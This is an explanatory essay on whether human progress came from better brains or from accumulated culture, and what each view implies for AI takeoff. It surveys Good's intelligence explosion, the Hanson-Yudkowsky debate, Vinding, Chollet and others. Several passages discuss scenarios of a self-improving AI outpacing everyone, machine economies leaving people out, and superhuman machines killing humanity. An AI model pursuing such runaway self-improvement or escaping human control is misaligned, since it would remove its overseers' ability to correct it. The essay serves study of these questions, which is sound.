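# How individual cognition and accumulated tools and institutions have grown in human history, and what the comparison implies for machine intelligence

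## The two quantities being compared

People today can do far more than people could 50,000 years ago, and much of the difference seems to come from tools, written knowledge and institutions. Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often appeal to this history but draw opposite lessons from it. Their disagreement is about two quantities that are easy to confuse: what a single mind can do, and what people can do with everything earlier generations left them.

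A child born 50,000 years ago would probably have learned to read if she had grown up today. As far as anyone can tell, her brain was capable of it, but her own society had no writing, farms or states. She lacked the work of the roughly 2,000 generations between her time and the present.

Nobody can run that experiment, so the "probably" is an inference from living people. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) collects 15 genetic studies of when the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoisan peoples separated from everyone else, the earliest division among living populations. The estimates centre on about 135,000 years ago. Populations on both sides of the division have full language, so the capacity for it presumably existed before they separated. The estimates vary widely, but even the lowest bound, 53,000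 years ago, predates the child.

Similar reasoning applies to reading, since people from every living population learn to read when taught. *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014) dates the invention of reading to about 5,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have built a brain system for it. According to *Primed for Reading* (Boyd, 2010), schooling instead adapts a small patch of the left hemisphere, which evolved to recognise objects, to decode letters.

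The inference is not conclusive, because populations went on exchanging genes after they separated, so a useful variant could have spread later. The evidence also doesn't show how quickly or how well the child would have learned. Some archaeologists have proposed that a late genetic change produced language about 40,000 years ago, when art becomes common at human sites. *Q&A: What is human language, when did it evolve and why should we care?* gives the main objection. Most of that art is European, and people had already spread out of Africa by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how the new capacity reached everyone else.

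The main events in the longer history are very unevenly spaced. The dates below for the split from chimpanzees, farming, industry and computers are the usual round figures. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* dates stone tools from Lomekwi in Kenya to about 3 million years ago, while *The mystery of language evolution* starts the stone tool record at 2.5 million.

| Event | Years ago (rough) | Generations ago, at 25 years each | Remark |
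|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 7 million | 260,000 | Genetic estimates vary widely |
| First known stone tools | 3 million | 120,000 | Lomekwi, Kenya |
| *Homo sapiens* | 230,000 | 9,200 | Date from Miyagawa and colleagues; some researchers prefer 300,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 | 480 | Later in most regions |
| Writing | 5,000 | 200 | Date from Ventura |
| Industry | 250 | 10 | Began in Britain |
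| Electronic computers | 80 | 3 | 1940s |

*Homo sapiens* has spent about 95 per cent of its existence without farms. Earlier toolmakers improved their tools only occasionally, according to *The mystery of language evolution*, and there is no sign of continual refinement until very recently. Some 250,000 generations passed between the split from chimpanzees and the first *Homo sapiens*, and ten have passed since the first factories. Natural selection can shift a trait within a few hundred generations, though, so the short time since farming began does not by itself show that people stayed the same.

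### Terms and measures

Individual cognition is what one person's brain can learn, remember and work out. Innate ability is the part that depends on inherited biology rather than on schooling, health or culture. The two need separate names because culture changes the brain. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* sets out the leading account of literacy, in which words compete with faces and objects for the same area of visual cortex, and learning to read shifts part of that area toward responding to words. A literate adult may therefore differ from an illiterate one in individual cognition, and even in brain tissue, without differing in innate ability.

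The psychologist Hans Eysenck drew a similar line. His definition is one of about 70 that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered from psychologists, AI researchers and dictionaries. Eysenck separated Intelligence A, the brain's anatomy and physiology, from Intelligence B, the way A shows itself in everyday behaviour, and from Intelligence C, the score on a test. Only C comes with a number attached. (His A is also a bit wider than innate ability, since schooling and nutrition alter the brain's anatomy too.)

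Tests of reasoning, memory and learning can measure individual cognition in living people, but they are a poor way to compare different kinds of mind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this doesn't show they cope with the world as flexibly as a person does. Innate ability can't be measured directly, even in living people. For the dead, researchers use braincase volume and ancient DNA, in which they count gene variants associated with longer schooling or higher test scores in people alive now. Both are weak proxies, because brain volume predicts ability only loosely and the DNA scores are based on people in modern societies with modern schools.

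Accumulated capability is what people can do because of the tools, knowledge and institutions they inherit. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes an illustration from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. The !Kung know how to find water and make arrow poison in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit know how to live on the Arctic ice, and the Ache know how to live in the forests of Paraguay. All three peoples have the same sort of brain, but a member of one would be in serious trouble in the country of another. Candidate measures of accumulated capability include energy use per person, economic output per person, the number of people a territory can feed and the number of distinct tools in use. These have all grown enormously over the long run, but they are indirect measures. Output, for example, can rise because someone found a coal seam, with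 no gain in knowledge.

This stock grows through cumulative culture, in which socially learned skills and knowledge improve over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton reduce the core of this process to four conditions: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats to produce successive improvements. The natural measure of cumulative culture is performance on a fixed task, tracked from one generation of learners to the next.

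Pigeons can meet all four. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, a homing pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an untrained partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new untrained one, and repeated this for five "generations". By the end, the chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs did.

So the process alone probably does not set people apart. A pigeon's route can only shorten until it is straight, whereas people combine inventions from different lines and find new uses for old ones, which makes further inventions possible. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) attributes the human difference to this open-endedness. Researchers in this field often treat a population whose members learn from one another, rather than the individual inventor,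 as the unit that produces innovation, and call it a collective brain.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" can refer to either quantity. A statement signed by 52 experts, included in Legg and Hutter's collection of some 70 definitions, uses it to mean cognitive ability, including reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter looked for what the definitions had in common and arrived at something broader: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They regard learning and understanding as implicit in this, because an agent without them would do poorly in many environments.

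Their definition is one of several. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which Monett and Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions. The most popular was Wang's, which 56 per cent agreed with and which defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources.

If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, it is hard to decide what counts as part of the agent. A person with a library, a laptop and a supply chain can achieve more goals than the same person without them. *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, an essay on Kaj Sotala's website, summarises the writer Magnus Vinding's book *Reflections on Intelligence* as arguing that the ability to achieve goals comes down to having tools, which include brain processes and vocal cords as well as machines, inherited ideas and the division of labour. On that reading, accumulated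 capability is intelligence, and human intelligence has already exploded.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly from Google DeepMind with both Legg and Hutter among its authors, defines superintelligence relative to people. This raises the same difficulty, because better technology makes people more capable and so the human level keeps moving. The report therefore holds the tools fixed. It requires a superintelligence to at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010.

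An argument from the AI debate shows how much depends on which sense of "intelligence" is meant. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an essay on Vinding's website, considers what would happen if a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software. It argues that shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back, and the task would again become one of advancing the whole economy. Intelligence could then explode basically only if the economy could, and recent growth trends give some reason to doubt that.

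If intelligence means achieving goals with all available tools, this is close to true by definition, and slow economic growth is direct evidence against an intelligence explosion. If it means cognitive ability, that conclusion does not follow, because a machine could go from checking mathematical proofs to finding deep new ones in a year when the world economy grew by three per cent. Growth figures would then be relevant only if better reasoning needs many more chips and power stations. Vinding may well be right that it does, but that claim needs its own evidence. Conversely, a machine that out-reasons every individual person would not necessarily match what an industrial society can do.

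### Good's argument and the appeal to history

The British statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the next step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention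 people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

An intelligence explosion now means a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. It is a case of recursive improvement, in which a process's output makes the same process work better in the next round. Good expected his machine by 2000, but the missed date does not affect his argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

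A more serious gap concerns the size of the improvements. Suppose each machine improves on the last, but by ten per cent, then five, then two and a half, halving each time. The improvements continue for ever, yet the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. Chalmers therefore needs a separate premise, that machines somewhat above the human level will lead to machines vastly above it (as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes this step and says the argument's defenders have not supported the growth they assume. Chalmers also points out an earlier assumption, that different systems can be ranked by intelligence at all, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. They accept a goal-based notion of general intelligence but see no non-arbitrary way to weight all possible goals and environments to produce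 one number, and without such a number there is no single quantity to explode. Their objection leaves open whether particular abilities, such as skill at AI research, could still grow very quickly.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. Forecasters describe it by its speed, which could range from days to many decades, and by how many actors take part. The two can vary independently. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* recounts a scenario by J. Storrs Hall in which no single system pulls ahead, yet a trading community of AIs grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion within a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

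Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters use human history as evidence. It is the only known case of a general intelligence growing greatly in power. Skulls and DNA provide evidence about individual minds, while tools, texts and economic estimates provide evidence about the growth of technology and institutions. What this history suggests about machines depends on whether capability rose mostly while minds stayed much the same or because minds improved. But it is a single case in which brains, population, language and technology all changed, sometimes together, and there is no second history in which only one of them changed.

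Some writers attribute most human progress to accumulated culture, and they expect machine intelligence to grow gradually too, through improvements that many actors make and share. Others attribute it to better brains, and expect a machine that can redesign its own mind to escape the limit that kept human progress slow. Still others think human history is a poor guide to machine intelligence, because machines learn, copy themselves and pass on what they know so differently from people.

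## The view that accumulated culture did the work

The argument that machine intelligence will grow as human culture did has several versions, which share most of these steps:

1. Innate ability has stayed nearly constant for tens of thousands of years.
2. Accumulated capability has grown enormously over the same period.
3. Something that stayed constant can't account for the growth, so the growth came from accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions.
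4. People built up this stock through a great many contributions, spread over whole populations and later whole economies.
5. Machine intelligence will grow in the same way, so no single system will race far ahead of the others.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) calls the two quantities in these steps "intelligence" and "techne".

The third step is less secure than it looks. A factor that never varied explains none of the growth, but that does not show what would happen if it did vary. Suppose a society's capability equals its stock of tools and knowledge multiplied by some function of innate ability. If the stock grows a thousandfold while ability stays fixed, accumulation accounts for all the growth in capability. Doubling ability might still double capability, multiply it by fifty, or barely change it, and history would look the same in all three cases.

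The fifth step has a related problem. A machine's closest equivalent to innate ability is its design and size, which developers change with every new model. Anyone who applies the human pattern to machines therefore needs a further reason to expect that these changes will matter little or spread quickly to everyone.

### Intelligence outside the head

One such reason is that the brain is only one tool among many, as Magnus Vinding argues in *Reflections on Intelligence*. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* lists his five kinds of tools: cognitive, anatomical, physical, cultural and societal. For instance, a dog's nose is an anatomical tool, and the division of labour is a societal tool that lets anyone buy a pencil that no single person could make.

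Vinding compares a tribe of thirty people with a troop of thirty chimpanzees. Without the knowledge of earlier generations, he writes, the two groups would have about equally little control over the Earth. People stand apart because they can accumulate much more information, especially through language, which lets each of them become "a well-connected neuron in the collective human brain".

Vinding accepts that this capacity is itself partly innate. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he names three mental differences between people and chimpanzees: people can learn language, they rely heavily on learning from others, and they cooperate closely within their own group. He also grants, in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, that innate differences between people clearly have consequences. But he rejects the idea of one master ability that controls all the other tools. He compares intelligence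 to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things, and remarks that nobody expects a country's GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because he grants in his *When Machines Improve Machines* that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly in the past.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, went further in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's response for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), quotes much of it. "Human intelligence is largely externalized," Chollet wrote, "contained not in our brain but in our civilization." He pointed to children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language, and to people with exceptional IQs, who do not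 gain exceptional control over the world. He concluded that the environment currently limits what people can do, rather than the brain. On this view, civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, and better brains will join that process without changing its character.

Neither example establishes so much. Yudkowsky replies that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly without visual input, yet nobody concludes that it is a blank slate and that all the information for seeing is stored in the environment. Children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to build a mind that could do without them. The wild children show that culture is necessary, but not how much the brain contributes. In response to the claim that brains are not the bottleneck, Yudkowsky asks what observation about the present world could justify concluding that brains running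 ten times faster would leave technological progress unchanged. It is hard to think of one because nobody has seen the experiment, which is also why the third step is insecure.

Chollet also held that civilisation's self-improvement has produced only linear progress. He thought physics advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky cites world GDP, which has grown exponentially, though he broadly agrees that recent science has not, which he blames on bureaucracy. They are partly measuring different things, since GDP is counted in dollars but progress in physics has no unit, so calling it linear is an impression. Another of Chollet's arguments is weaker now. He observed in 2017 that AI systems were all extremely specialised, in playing Go for instance, but a single language model now translates, writes software and passes professional exams.

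In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects, and they would rather drop the word "intelligence". They see few biological differences between ancestral and modern people, but modern people can alter the planet's climate, which makes them "superintelligent" by the standards of people without technology. For the same reason, they compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than those people.

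Chess fits that comparison poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person playing with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, which matters in chess but, they think, in few other tasks. They predict that only a few real-world cognitive tasks will resemble chess, and that forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests will not be among them. Their case therefore depends on a prediction about how many important tasks resemble chess, which the history of human tools can't settle.

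### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson defended the fourth step in the most detail. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson begins by asking whether an investor should believe the pitch of an imaginary company, UberTool. The company says it has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and go on improving the tools until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries.

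The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help in building better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a lead in such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving their own tools. Hanson doubts that showing Engelbart a modern computer would have helped much. He argues that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

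Yudkowsky's explanation is that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He says the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round is what matters, and a mouse doesn't make its inventor much better at inventing. Engelbart is a single case, and it fits both accounts.

Hanson applies the dispute to AI by dividing a system into architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and content, meaning everything small and modular. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers keep to common standards so that they can share it, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. A lone project could win only if there were many powerful architectural insights for it to find in close succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply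 it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough. In the AI research he had seen, people mostly rearranged a few old architectural ideas. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his similar view of human evolution, that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share content at all. He argued that if two systems of different design each learn what an apple is, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, and the builder of a third system will find it easier to have it learn from scratch than to import what the others learned. Hanson answered that academics neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, and that commercial developers try much harder to make their systems compatible.

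Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something right. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, one architecture, the transformer, has dominated AI for most of the last decade, which is closer to Hanson's world of common standards. Hanson also insisted that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models did so by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. But he expected the inheritance to take another form. He had hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand, and he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Training on raw text has taken AI much further than that remark suggested it could. Developers also still mostly train large new models from scratch, much as Yudkowsky expected, although they often use the output of older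 models as training material.

### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding separately argues that the difference between machines and people will not be like the difference between people and chimpanzees. Two of the differences between people and chimpanzees, he writes, are steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and therefore no science, while people have theories that cover most of what they observe. Chimpanzees also have no technology that improves from one generation to the next. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a greater mind could only refine the predictions, and future biologists can't discover evolution by natural selection again.

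He adds that these steps came long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, in a species that presumably had the potential for them from early on. The difference between chimpanzees and modern people is therefore largely a difference between early and modern people, produced by culture.

The argument is strongest against the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Someone who knows physics can already set limits on what any machine could do, because signals can't travel faster than light and computation needs energy. The argument is weaker as a reason to expect a small gap in power. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI argues that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. Europeans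 in 1517 already had language, mathematics, books and steadily improving tools. They were well past both of Vinding's steps, yet 500 years of further refinement produced methods they couldn't have followed. Knowing the general limits on an opponent is also little help in beating it, just as knowing the rules of chess is little help in beating a computer.

There may be other steps from zero to one that we can't foresee, just as nobody could have foreseen writing before it existed.

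### What chess ratings can show

Vinding also uses chess to dispute Yudkowsky's long-standing claim that the distance between the dullest person and Einstein is tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top and go far beyond it. Vinding replies that in chess, at least, the human range is very wide and the space above it is small.

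Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the weaker player is *d* points behind, the standard formula for that player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Every 400 points therefore multiplies the odds by ten. The ratings below are Vinding's, and the last column shows how far each one falls below his figure for the best possible machine.

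| Player | Elo rating | Points below the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Early beginner | 300 | 3,300 |
| Novice | 800 | 2,800 |
| Expert | 2,000 to 2,199 | 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak | 2,882 | 718 |
| Best possible machine (an estimate) | 3,600 | 0 |

Carlsen was about 2,600 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the ceiling. If human ability occupied a narrow band far below the limit, we would expect him to be closer to the beginner than to the ceiling. Vinding estimates that a player rated 700 points below an opponent would score around 1.5 per cent. The Elo formula gives 1.7 per cent, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

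The trouble is that rating points only predict a player's results against other players at one game, and the game sets the ceiling. They have no natural zero and don't measure how well a player understands anything. A child who has learned never to lose at noughts and crosses is already as good at it as any possible machine, because the game leaves no room for improvement. This doesn't show that her mind is near the limit of possible minds. Chess is far deeper, but a strong player who makes few mistakes may be able to draw against a perfect one, and the rating system treats draws as a sign that two players are close in strength. Many other activities, such as designing medicines or computer chips, have no obvious point at which more skill stops helping.

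Even within chess, a 700-point gap is large, giving the stronger player odds of about 56 to 1. In a war or a market, being far better than a beginner would do little to help a side facing those odds.

The lower part of the scale has a different weakness. A beginner can gain hundreds of points in a few years of lessons without any change in innate ability, and Carlsen learned from centuries of recorded games and from other strong players. Much of the distance between 300 and 2,882 therefore comes from training. That fits Vinding's view of culture well, but it can't refute Yudkowsky's claim that all human brains share nearly the same design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* raises the same doubt about large performance differences in general, since they may come from learning or separate skills rather than general ability.

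Vinding calls chess a limited example. A second part of his argument, which depends less on the rating scale, is that computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. AI Impacts likewise finds that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 points to 2,800. Go programs took around 25 years to cross most of the human range, and checkers programs took about forty to go from respectable amateur to world class. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) calls the pattern "very convincing" and weighs it against the intuitive appeal of Yudkowsky's picture.

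Years of work are a better guide than rating points to how fast AI will pass through the human range. They are also better evidence for Vinding's side, since they show that the crossing was not quick even though human brains are similar. But they reflect how fast human engineers improved the programs, and AI Impacts warns that the crossing could take much less time if systems improved themselves. It also warns that most of its cases are board games. In one of the exceptions, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI went from the level of the lower champions to beyond the best player in only two or three years, although that is a smaller part of the range. All of these cases concern single skills. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that minds can't be ranked on a single scale, there may be no general crossing whose length could be measured.

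### Shared growth without slow growth

The argument from accumulation seems to imply that AI progress will be both widely shared and slow, but its defenders agree much more about the first than the second. Chollet expected roughly linear progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change society, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because people would still have to build applications and learn to use them. Vinding doubts that growth will explode. Hanson rejects the idea of a single runaway AI, but he takes seriously the possibility that world economic growth will become a hundred or a thousand times faster within the next century. He thinks a widely shared transition could be over in several years.

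Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further than any of them and expect an explosion because intelligence is collective. They argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit of thought without changing individual brains. Language let knowledge build up without anyone having to reconstruct the whole of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved part of the work into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next unit to be a society of eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), in which intelligence will grow as a city grows. They even find a small society inside single reasoning models, whose reasoning takes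 the form of an internal argument.

Their first example doesn't fit the pattern. They begin with primates, whose intelligence rose with the size of their groups, and cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. It holds that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, so in this case individual brains improved along with the social change. Language presumably needed some change in the brain too. Writing and bureaucracy are much stronger cases, since they arose too recently for a new kind of brain to explain them.

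The argument also depends on what "plural" means. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, hand out subtasks and then combine the results. A million such copies would be a society in their sense. But if one company owned them all and they pursued one goal, they would be a single competitor in Hanson's sense, and the company could pull as far ahead as UberTool hoped to. MIRI replies more generally that a hundred agents have the same practical effects as one if they behave coherently when seen from outside. "Intelligence is social" therefore supports "no one will dominate" only if there are separate owners who trade or let their discoveries leak. Early history doesn't guarantee that no one will dominate. Hanson himself says that some very early innovations had far more unequal results than farming and industry did, and that the present form of life seems to have wiped out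 every other.

Adding minds is also different from accumulating knowledge. Garry Kasparov once won a single game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the game to show how poorly human brains combine. The game counts against large committees, but it does not weaken the case for culture, because Kasparov had also inherited the chess knowledge of his predecessors.

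### Tacit knowledge and a community of machines

If most capability lies outside individual minds, a new machine would need access to it. Vinding thinks this would hold any AI back for a long time, because people have never written most of it down. Oil rig workers know how to turn the right handles, and everyone knows something about reading faces, but they could not fully explain how they do it. A newcomer has to learn such things by repeated trial and error, so a system trying to expand the economy would have to work with the people who already knew them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly conclude that because much of what an organisation knows is tacit, AI systems may have to learn each sector separately, and sometimes each organisation.

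In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Kaj Sotala calls this argument compelling but says recent progress has weakened it. He argues that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which was fast becoming one of AI's strengths. Computers already outperformed people at recognising faces, one of Vinding's examples. Google's data centres were already highly optimised when a learning system from DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, improved their power efficiency by 15 per cent.

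Sotala also suggests that machines could make much of the old knowledge unnecessary. Firms that profit from AI will install more sensors and reorganise their work to suit it. Amazon's warehouses already stored goods in an order that made little sense to people, and software directed workers to them. A machine that runs such a warehouse does not need to learn what an experienced storekeeper knew.

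Another of his examples, Uber's plan to replace its drivers with self-driving cars, gives a rough test. Uber later had to sell that unit, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, and self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars did eventually learn to drive, which supports Sotala's view that machines can acquire tacit skill. They learned slowly because mistakes on the road kill people, so developers could not run millions of careless trials. This supports Vinding's view that acquiring such skill takes a long time. Machines should learn faster when they can practise a skill in simulation.

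Sotala accepts much of Vinding's picture but draws a more alarming conclusion from it. He relies on J. Storrs Hall, who argued that a self-improving AI would do best to trade. Everyone else would be making improvements while it worked on its own design, so it should concentrate on what it did best and buy the rest. At first its partners would include people. But if machines thought a thousand times faster than people, a job that took an hour of thinking would feel like an hour's wait to a machine that hired another machine, and like six weeks to one that hired a person. For purely mental work, machines would come to trade with one another and leave people out, which is how the trading community in Hall's scenario grows.

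Such a community would build up knowledge through many small contributions, as the accumulation argument requires, and it could still outpace humanity. Sotala writes that, depending on how long the community took to grow, the result might look no different from the takeoff of a single AI. The advantage in speed applies only to thinking, though. A machine that needed something manufactured might as well order it from people, and would have to wait for it to be made and delivered.

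## The view that better brains did the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the opposing view, agrees that brains have changed little since farming began, while what people can do has changed enormously. But he thinks this history shows only how far one design of brain can go. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) attributes all known technological progress to "essentially constant human brain architectures". Farmers, scientists and engineers could use the gains from one discovery to make the next, but they could not use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better ways of thinking.

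The brain's design did change earlier, between the last ancestor that people shared with chimpanzees and the first *Homo sapiens*. By most measures the change was modest. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figure, or three times by Vinding's. Apart from a larger prefrontal cortex, its gross anatomy looks much the same, and evolution had only a few hundred thousand generations to alter it. Yet people have landed on the Moon, and no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one rocket engineer. If such a small change in design made that possible, another might make as large a difference.

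Yudkowsky still holds this view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, attributes humans' power over other animals to their intelligence and warns that machines more intelligent than humans would kill everyone.

### Returns on cognitive investment

Whether another change would have as large an effect depends on how much further improvement each round of recursive improvement brings, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

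He explains the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. Neutrons multiply if *k* is above one and die away if it is below one. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* would have been below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

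For an AI, too, the size of the return on an improvement matters, and so does how long it takes to arrive. A system that improves itself by rewriting its software can use the gain at once to make further improvements, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If *k* is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if improvement grows only as the logarithm of effort, a thousand units of effort yield 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those to the effort raises the yield to just 6.915. If *k* is slightly above one, machines gradually speed up world growth as they take over more of the thinking, a view he loosely attributes to Hanson. If *k* is well above one and reinvestment is quick, the result is an intelligence explosion. He expects the explosion, and much of his evidence comes from human evolution.

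### What human evolution suggests

By Yudkowsky's dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern people. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He concedes that these species are arbitrary milestones and that it is hard to say how much cognition improved between them. Natural selection probably also acted more strongly on brains as hominids came to depend on them, so equal periods need not mean equal amounts of selection.

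A better argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would keep the saving and end up with smaller brains. Hominid brains grew instead, so greater efficiency must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.

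Yudkowsky also uses a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the mutation has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, and doing so takes about 768 generations. A change to the brain that gave only a tiny advantage would nearly always have disappeared. He concludes that the returns on successive improvements can't have fallen very far, or brains would have stopped improving.

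All of this evidence concerns reproduction, though, and the number of an animal's descendants is an unreliable measure of how well it thinks. Yudkowsky grants that being slightly cleverer than rivals for mates might bring many more children. The benefits of larger brains may also have come to outweigh their drawbacks because there was more to learn from other people, in which case culture was making larger brains more useful. So we have fairly good evidence that better brains gave a net reproductive advantage over a long period, but much poorer evidence about how much reasoning improved.

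Yudkowsky then points out that natural selection can't plan ahead. It has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because it is hard to reach one through intermediate forms that are useful in themselves. If such a process could turn an ape's brain into a human one, he argues, engineers who can foresee problems should manage comparable improvements much faster. Natural selection also didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would get better at design as it improved.

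This assumes there is much to gain above the human level. Yudkowsky thinks there is, because people are badly suited to much of what they now do. Most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having some hundred trillion synapses. He also sees no reason why improvement should suddenly become much harder just past the human level. That is a fair argument against a sudden limit there, but it doesn't rule out the gains shrinking gradually.

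### A library for chimpanzees

Suppose someone gave a complete modern library, with patient teachers, to a group of infant chimpanzees and to a group of human infants. Thirty years later, some of the humans could be running a hospital, but none of the chimpanzees could, even with a bigger library. Psychologists have tried milder versions of this experiment with real apes and children. Yudkowsky imagines going further and copying skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. He argues that even then, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

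| | With nothing inherited | With a full library and teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Very little | Very little |
| People | Very little | Modern civilisation |
| A better-designed mind | Unknown | Unknown |

Human history has moved from left to right along the middle row. It shows how much a library adds to a human brain, but it provides no evidence about the bottom row, because nobody has yet given a library to a mind much better than a human one.

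We can't learn what varying a factor would do from a record in which it never varied, whether the factor is brains or something else. A farmer who has given every field the same amount of water each year for thirty years can credit his rising harvests to new seed, but he has learned nothing about what more water would do.

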